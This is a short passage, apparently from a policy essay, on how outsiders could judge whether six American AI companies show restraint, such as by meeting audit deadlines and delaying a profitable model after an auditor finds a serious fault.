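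Evidence of restraint at home will come sooner. By February 2027, outsiders should know whether the six American companies met their own deadlines. But a company can easily hire an auditor without changing anything. It would be stronger evidence of restraint if an auditor found a serious fault, the company held back a profitable model until engineers had fixed it, and the White House did not complain that the delay was helping China.
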